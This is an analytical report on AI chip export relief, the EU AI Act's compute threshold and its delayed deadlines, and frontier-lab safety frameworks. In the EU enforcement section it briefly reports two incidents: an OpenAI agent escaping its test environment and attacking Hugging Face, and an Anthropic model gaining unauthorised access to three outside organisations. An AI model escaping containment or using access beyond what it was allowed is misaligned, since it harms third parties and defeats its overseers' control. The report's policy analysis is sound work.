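Nvidia obtained relief for its H20 chip through a bargain. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, although the published limits had not changed. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's speed in exchanging data or reading memory. The company had developed the H20 for the Chinese market and announced a $5.5 billion charge (dpa-AFX, *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*, 2026). A company that designs a product for one narrow gap in a rule risks having stock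 with no other buyers if the regulator closes the gap.

In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences after all. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China. He said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

The H20 did not change between April and August, and a payment to the Treasury did not reduce any danger it posed to national security. If the chip posed no danger, Nvidia should not have had to pay. Accepting a small risk for a good price is a coherent policy, but the government had presented the licence requirement to Nvidia as a security measure, and it published no estimate of the risk to compare with the price.

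### The H200: criteria after a deal

The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but more memory, which is also faster. Its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra (2026). Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

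The main conditions, which come from the rule and from Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), serve different purposes.

| Condition | What it is for |
|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB per second | Keeps the newest chips out of China |
| Independent testing in the United States | Confirms what the chip can do |
| Buyers must screen their own customers | Makes it harder for prohibited users to get access |
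| No loss of manufacturing capacity for American customers | Protects supply at home |
| Shipments to China of no more than half the quantity shipped to American customers | Limits China's share |
| A 25 per cent tariff | Raises revenue |

The rule also limits memory speed, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had left out in 2023. An official could apply most of these criteria to any applicant, but the bureau (2026) named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the main limit fits them closely. Introl, a data-centre contractor, calculates in its blog post *BIS Reverses Course* that the MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, which is 1 per cent below the limit of 21,000. The government seems to have set the 2026 limit to fit chips it had already decided to release, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit an existing limit.

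Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with any particular chip. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that controls should evolve with technology and that sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Letting controls evolve makes sense if the aim is to keep China a fixed distance behind, because a limit that never rises eventually covers ordinary products. It makes less sense if the aim is to deny China a particular capability, because an H200 remains just as useful to a weapons designer after newer chips appear.

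The US government collected the 25 per cent charge as an import tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer therefore had to send the chips to the United States to be taxed before they went on to China. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* explains that this routing made Chinese officials worry about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips, so the method of payment may have made the relief less attractive.

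The argument for charging for relief depended on the assumption that each complying firm prevented the same amount of harm, but with chips the harm depends on the buyer. A laboratory training an advanced model for the armed forces may value an H200 far more than an online shop does, and so be more willing to pay the tariff. The tariff therefore cannot replace checks on buyers. It also gives the government a financial interest in approving more sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter of 2026, and a 25 per cent tariff would raise $600 million if it applied to the full price of all of them.

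The payments for the H20 and H200 are the kind of bargain that Epstein warned about. Such a system puts small competitors at a disadvantage. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, brokered the H200 arrangement directly with Trump. But AMD's chip also qualified under the same rule, so the benefit was not limited to the company that lobbied for it.

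### Do sales hold back Chinese chipmakers?

The strategic case for selling is that export bans protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition. If companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on developing better chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms intensified their work on AI chips after 2022, and that American officials seem to have concluded that selling H200s could slow China's push for independence from foreign chips while the newest chips remained banned.

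The argument depends on China's government letting its companies buy. In February 2026 Nvidia got a US licence to export a small number of H200s but did not know whether China would let any in, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. The United States later approved ten Chinese buyers, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, which has been encouraging companies to use domestic chips. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already described China as rejecting the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy, according to a note in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

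Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, nearly five times the number of H800s DeepSeek used to train V3. Each H200 has the same TPP as an H800 and much faster links.

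Beijing's reluctance is some evidence that American sales would hurt Chinese chipmakers, since otherwise it would have less reason to block them. But the United States cannot count on this effect, because China can admit enough chips to help its AI companies and keep out the rest to protect Huawei. The licences would then help Chinese AI developers without doing much to slow Chinese chipmakers. Nobody has yet shown how many domestic chips Chinese companies would have bought if H200s had been freely available.

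On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang had left the company the week before, but Chinese resistance would be enough to explain the decision. The same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy the next generation of chips, Blackwell, in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Chinese buyers who expect that have less reason to accept the H200 on the present terms.

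### A new threshold for rented computing power

A Chinese company can also rent American chips in a data centre abroad without importing any. On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule against this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million. The rule also covers companies from several other countries, including Russia and Iran. The TPP limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

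The rule applies even to chips already in place. Data centres that were serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported a bill in Congress, apparently assuming it needed new authority. Data centres may therefore challenge the rule in court.

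Customers can stay under the new limit by dividing their orders. The bureau anticipated this by adding together "linked" data centres, which share computing resources or workloads. But a company that rents 7,000 chips, with 700 at each of ten separate sites, would seem to remain below the limit at every site. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could run many copies of a trained model.

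The rule also exempts computing that a customer uses only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show. Companies must file a notice to claim the exemption. The same chips can train other models, so the exemption will work only if someone checks what the customer runs on them.

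## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold, its rebuttal and its postponed deadlines

American export rules limit the speed of chips, whereas the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold for the total computation used to train a model. The threshold applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can handle many kinds of task. If a company trains one with more than 10^25 computing operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale.

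The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate the number. A company can multiply the number of its chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the time they run. By this method, 10,000 Nvidia H100s working at half their top speed reach the threshold in about 23 days. For many language models there is a simpler formula:

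operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25 operations, which is above it.

A company above the threshold has to notify the Commission, test its model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. Companies with smaller general-purpose models have to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Those that release a model free of charge under an open-source licence can skip the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, so crossing the threshold adds more duties for them than for other companies. The Commission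 can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Rebutting the presumption

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan how much compute they will use in advance, so they may have to give notice before training has finished. In the same notice, a company may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

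The law ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, so a company can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model lags behind them. It has to supply test results, or forecasts if training has not finished. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because the underlying risk remains and the company has to keep managing it.

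The company must comply while it waits for the Commission's answer, so it can't delay its duties by filing a weak case. Small American refineries, by contrast, could put off buying biofuel credits while the EPA considered their petitions. If the Commission accepts the company's argument, the extra duties end, and the company must report any substantial change in the facts.

The rebuttal should get easier with time for a model just over the threshold, because the best models keep improving. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, report that the computation used for training has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest model in a given year would have used a sixteenth as much computation as the largest model two years later.

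The procedure's main weakness is that the company supplies the evidence. A carmaker in 1972 could support its claim for relief by failing its own emission tests, and an AI company could similarly make little effort to find out what its model can do. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to run its own evaluations, which makes testing too little riskier for the company.

No company appears to have announced a successful rebuttal. The Commission has been able to decide on rebuttals since August 2025, but it must protect business secrets, so outsiders might not hear of a successful one.

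### Other relief in the act

The act contains several other forms of relief, and two of them concern a separate category of "high-risk" systems.

| Relief | Who decides | Ground | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | The Commission | The model poses no systemic risk | Until the facts change |
| Reassessment of a model the Commission has designated | The Commission | New reasons since the designation | Until the Commission designates the model again |
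| A higher threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Technical progress | Until the next change |
| Later deadline for older models | Nobody; it is automatic | Release before 2 August 2025 | To 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk derogation, Article 6(3) | The company itself | The system does not materially influence decisions | As long as the conditions hold |
| Public security derogation, Article 46 | A national authority | Exceptional reasons, such as public security | Until the normal checks are complete |

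The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities or reach are equivalent to those of models above it. Like the American threat to ban redesigned chips, this gives companies less reason to stop just short of the threshold. A company can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, and every six months after that.

If the Commission raised the threshold, it would relieve every company between the old number and the new one without any of them having to apply. It does not appear to have used this power yet.

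The later deadline for older models may also cover their updates, because the Commission treats everything a company builds on the same large training run as one model. A company that keeps improving a model from June 2025 therefore seems to keep the later deadline. But the same definition moves the model closer to the compute threshold, because the operations used in later training count toward the original total.

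Companies with newer models had duties from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It also promised "particular consideration" to companies releasing their first systemic-risk model.

The high-risk rules cover uses such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, however much computation went into the system. Under Article 6(3), a company can decide without an official's prior approval that a listed system is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The company must record its reasons, and it cannot use this exemption for a system that profiles people. But it could describe a tool that shapes a decision as merely preparing for one.

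Article 46 is a true waiver because it lets a national authority allow the use of a high-risk system before anyone has finished checking that it meets the rules. In an emergency, the police can start using a system and request authorisation afterwards, but if the authority refuses, they must stop and discard the results. The Commission and other member states have 15 days to object to an authorisation. Unlike the American president's exemptions from toxic air limits, this waiver covers a specific system and outsiders can challenge it quickly.

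Nobody has needed either derogation yet, because the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

### Which operations count

The Commission's general rule is that a company must count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities, but there are several exceptions.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the company's later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material written by a model) | Yes |
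| Training earlier models whose parameters become part of the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a "teacher" model from which the new model learns | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |
| Answering users' questions after release | No |

If a company generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100. Industry lobbyists had wanted to exclude synthetic data because they thought it infeasible to isolate the computation used to generate the part that ends up in the final training data.

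An estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25.

Companies often modify models that others have released. As a guide, the Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, another company could add almost 2 × 10^25 without taking on any duties, although that is nearly twice the 10^25 threshold for a new model. The Commission ties the cutoff to the original model's computation because, it reasons, the same change takes more computation on a larger model. If the original model poses systemic risk and the modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much computation it took, the cutoff is a third of 10^25.

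This test seems to leave a gap. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the second company has added only 31 per cent of the original compute, so it is unclear whether either company owes the systemic-risk duties. The Commission could still designate the model.

### Counting the computation a developer saves

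The rule on teacher models matters more, because distillation can give a student model much of its teacher's capability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose a teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Training the student takes 1.5 × 10^24, and generating private training material with the teacher takes another 1 × 10^24. The student's total, which excludes the teacher's own training, is 2.5 × 10^24, a quarter of the threshold.

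If the teacher is also on the European market, its developer must meet the systemic-risk duties for it anyway. The gap is larger if the company only uses the teacher internally. Even then, the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product, and the Commission could argue that teaching the student is such a process.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would treat much of the computation a developer saves as if it had been spent. In general terms, they recommend that:

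- fine-tuning should count once it is large enough to create new general abilities, which they put at about 15 per cent of the original training;
- a student model should face a lower threshold, or take on the duties whenever its teacher is over the threshold;
- a model that a developer builds by enlarging a smaller trained one should also face a lower threshold;
- unusually heavy computation at the time of use should count as the amount of training it replaces.

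The last recommendation addresses models that give better answers when they work longer on each request, for instance by drafting many solutions and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos cite estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation on a request can make up for roughly 100 times less training. The developer pays for this extra computation on every request, so it is a poor way to serve millions of people, but it is affordable for a few valuable tasks, which could include a serious cyberattack.

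The principle is fair, since companies would have the same duties for equally capable models. But the conversion rates are uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that they come from experiments not designed to measure these savings, and the rates differ from task to task. A main reason for choosing a proxy was that a company could tell from its own records whether it was over the threshold, and it no longer could if the rules used these rates.

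Heim and Koessler would instead simplify the count by including only the main training run. They found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much computation as that run, and thought it impractical to measure again after every change. That was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put much more computation into the later stages of training. The Commission's rule, which counts those stages but not use after release, is a workable compromise for now.

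### Computation as a first filter

Critics of compute thresholds point out that developers would save computation even without a threshold, because it is expensive. Better methods also keep reducing the computation a given ability requires, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher whose 2024 essay Heim and Koessler answer, warned that such thresholds could quickly become obsolete. DeepSeek's V3 supports her argument. Its training took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 5 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at half their top 16-bit speed. By that estimate, a model close to the best of its time was well below the European threshold.

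Heim and Koessler accept that computation is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. They defend it as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. Tests of those models should then determine what precautions each one needs. They argue that no other measure is available early enough. Nobody can test a model's abilities before training it or count its users before releasing it, but a developer can estimate the computation in advance. Outsiders such as cloud-computing companies can also check the figure without learning the developer's secrets.

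The AI Act largely follows this approach, because crossing the threshold leads first to testing and risk assessment. If a model above the threshold is harmless, its developer has to do some unnecessary work but can use the rebuttal. The developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has none of these duties unless the Commission notices the model and designates it. Better training methods make such models more likely, so the Commission's willingness to designate models matters more for safety than its handling of rebuttals.

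Heim and Koessler see reasons to move the threshold in either direction. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Regulators might raise it if large models prove less dangerous than they feared, or if cheaper computing brings many small developers over the threshold.

They also consider the threshold hard to game, because using less computation generally produces a less able model. How much less able depends on how much the developer has to cut. Pistillo and Villalobos use a rule of thumb that 14.4 per cent more training lowers a model's prediction error by 2 per cent. The table applies that rule to developers that cut their training to 10^25 operations and change nothing else.

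| Planned operations | Cut needed | Increase in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 17% | 3% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 50% | 11% |
| 10^26 | 90% | 41% |

The rule is rough, especially for the largest cut, but it suggests that only a developer near the threshold can get below it without losing much capability. A company competing to build the most powerful model would fall far behind if it did so. Gaming of this kind would therefore mostly remove mid-sized models from the Commission's view, while distillation could remove much more capable ones.

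### Is there a cluster below 10^25?

If developers stop short of the threshold, models should cluster just below it. There seems to be no published evidence of such a cluster, and the available data would be unlikely to reveal one. Pistillo and Villalobos counted only about 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and many developers had not published their figures. Economists who studied Japanese cars knew each car's weight, whereas outsiders have to estimate a model's training computation, and their error can easily exceed the width of a cluster. The Commission is not much better able to detect one, since companies below the threshold do not have to notify it.

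Even a clear cluster would not prove gaming, because every developer has a reason to use less computation even without a legal threshold.

For example, the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates the computation used to train AI models, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found that extra reasoning training after the main run improved a model more per dollar than a larger main run did. Epoch also said that OpenAI could do this extra training sooner with a smaller model, and that competition gave it a reason to hurry. Epoch expected later models to use more computation again.

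Both models were very probably above 10^25 operations, so OpenAI would not have avoided any European duty by using less compute. To show that a developer had gamed the threshold, an investigator would need evidence of its reasons, such as internal plans showing that it chose the size of a training run with the law in mind.

### How the high-risk deadlines moved

The high-risk duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Companies were expected to rely on technical standards explaining how to comply, but the European standards bodies fell behind schedule in writing them. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties only after it had confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected that condition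 and chose fixed dates.

| Type of system | Original date | Commission's proposal | Date adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission's confirmation, but no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the confirmation, but no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's version would have ensured that companies had instructions before they had to comply. But companies employ many of the experts who write the standards, so those that wanted more time would have had a reason to let the drafting drag on. Carmakers in the 1970s had a similar incentive. Companies willing to comply would also have found it hard to plan around a date that depended on the standards.

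Fixed dates solve both problems, but Parliament and the Council chose the latest dates that the Commission's proposal allowed. Under that proposal, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 October 2026 that everything was ready, the first duties would have started on 1 April 2027, eight months earlier than under the final law.

Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators failed to reach an expected agreement in late April 2026 because they disagreed about which products to cover, even though they were under pressure to finish before the August deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says the amending law was published on 24 July. The law took effect three days later, less than a week before the first duties would have begun.

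Supporters of the delay argued that without standards, companies would spend heavily on compliance and might have to start again once the standards appeared. Civil-society groups objected that the delay rewarded companies that had not prepared and left people unprotected for longer when software helped decide whether they got a job or a loan. The supporters have a good case for duties that need a technical method, such as measuring a system's accuracy, but a weaker one for simple duties, such as telling job applicants that an AI system is helping to assess them. The legislators could have kept the original date for the simple duties.

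The delay also has a lasting effect, because the act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have 16 more months to sell recruitment or credit systems that may never have to comply. They also have some reason to expect another extension, because the EU moved this deadline only days before it arrived.

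The amending law relaxed the rules but also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### The first months of enforcement

The postponement did not cover the systemic-risk duties. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, has been able to demand documents, test models, order them corrected or withdrawn from the market, and impose fines. Its evaluation unit is small for that task, with 36 staff according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

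Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

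Some requests followed two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether the act applies. One possible difficulty is that the duties cover models on the European market, while developers also test models they have not released.

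*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. As of early December, no fine appears to have followed.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, urged the EU to check what developers declare, including how much compute they use. Without such checks, a company that wrongly places itself below the threshold does not notify the AI Office and may never hear from it. Cloud companies could supply independent figures for their customers, but some of the largest developers own their data centres.

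Political pressure may also limit enforcement. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". If the Commission avoided fining American developers for fear of retaliation, they would get relief without applying for it or meeting any condition. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that called for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

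## Company safety frameworks and the American state laws that enforce them

The EU decides which models to examine mainly by counting computation. The largest AI developers have written their own safety frameworks, which use capability thresholds based on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines a capability threshold as the point at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. METR lists twelve companies with such a framework, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

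Company safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027, and Illinois has its own law, SB 315. Each developer still writes most of the standard it must meet, so it can also change that standard.

### What a framework promises

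OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets two capability levels in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" in an area such as cybersecurity until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A model that capable could do serious damage if it were stolen or acted on its own inside the company.

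Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a written safety case before the company can release a model widely. In April 2026 the company updated its description of the framework to add "tracked" capability levels in some areas (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has four thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the company's plan for each one and what it thinks the whole industry should do. One threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For these models, Anthropic plans to keep filters on dangerous requests, pay outsiders who find ways around them, and guard the model against theft.

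Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if progress doubles, meaning that two years of ordinary progress happen in one, automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, better methods and more computation normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, so progress has doubled if training becomes 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective in a year. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

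A model's potential for harm depends more directly on its capabilities than on the computation used to train it. But a company has to interpret many tests to decide whether a model could help a novice build a weapon, and the company's own leaders make that decision.

### Relief without a regulator

The frameworks let a company relax its commitments by changing their text, pointing to its rivals, or judging that a model is still below a threshold.

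| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether the safeguards are good enough | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| How rivals matter | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them |
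| Published versions | Nine, from September 2023 to July 2026 | Two, from December 2023 to April 2025 | Four, from May 2024 to April 2026 |

Changing a framework's text is the broadest form of relief because it applies to every later model. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped persuasion as a risk category. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and noted that the first version had set a Critical level for models able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Under the revised framework, a model with that ability would trigger no safeguards.

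The same revision added the clause on rivals, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for such a clause is that attackers can already use the careless company's model, so strict safeguards elsewhere may prevent little harm and drive customers to that company. But several developers may reason this way at once. Suppose the careless release creates a 5 per cent yearly chance of a serious attack. If four other developers then relax their safeguards and each adds half a percentage point, the chance rises to 7 per cent, although each can truthfully call its own contribution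 small. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far they can relax their safeguards, but the least careful developer still sets that limit.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the company's current framework, calls the framework an improvement overall but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement. The framework's new tracked levels may give earlier warning, but the company still decides how to respond.

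### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Its 2024 revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened several details. The company had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse.

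In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its stricter "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. Anthropic said the main danger from biological knowledge came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, rather than from employees stealing the model. That may well be right, but the company narrowed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

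Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025 also contained forms of relief that resembled waivers. If the company could not install the required safeguards immediately, it could use interim measures, as long as those measures reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

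Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if its rivals do not. A short appendix, as worded in July 2026, still commits Anthropic to delay in certain situations.

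| Situation once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until Anthropic's own measures are as good |
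| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would become unable to do safety research on advanced models. It also says it can no longer specify which tests and safeguards future models will need.

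Critics objected to the change and to attempts to play it down. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one argued that Anthropic had originally stated clearly when it would pause, and had presented this as unconditional. The critic added that if the company had always meant the promise to depend on its rivals, it could have said so. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, which includes the loss of the unilateral commitments.

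Anthropic's argument resembles the case for an escape clause, but an escape clause leaves the promise in force until the shock arrives. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and its old footnote already made an exception for much of that situation. The company could have kept the commitment and used the exception if a careless rival appeared. Instead, it now makes no promise to delay when it has a close and less careful competitor, which is when it is most likely to face pressure.

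The old commitment also gave Anthropic a reason to develop safeguards early, because it could not release its next model without them. Without that deadline, a company can gain more by not investing in compliance, as the carmakers could. Anthropic hopes to keep up the pressure with a public "Frontier Safety Roadmap", whose goals it grades openly but does not treat as hard commitments. There is some evidence that this can work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters, almost three months ahead of its target. That goal also served the company's commercial interests, so meeting it is only weak evidence that the roadmap can make Anthropic act against them.

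### Has progress doubled?

Whether Anthropic's threshold for AI research has been crossed depends heavily on definition and judgement. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant a doubling in AI progress, not in its researchers' productivity. On 8 July it narrowed the threshold again. Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing. It reasoned that other factors might keep offsetting the help from AI, so the trend need not accelerate.

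METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models as of 15 July, one week later. Anthropic's public August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The review agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold.

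This kind of measurement is far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's wider investigation, published the same day in November, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read that investigation as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

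On 9 November Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, that the company had met it. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, as the policy allows. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first covers a single model and the second covers where the research is heading.

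Anthropic declared the threshold met even though the measurements left room to deny it, which weighs against the suspicion that a company will always find itself below its own threshold. However, it did so after an outside evaluator had examined its data, and while securities law penalized misleading investors. The decision also had milder consequences than it would have had under the old policy. It requires Anthropic to get an external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers highly capable models, but it triggers no automatic pause.

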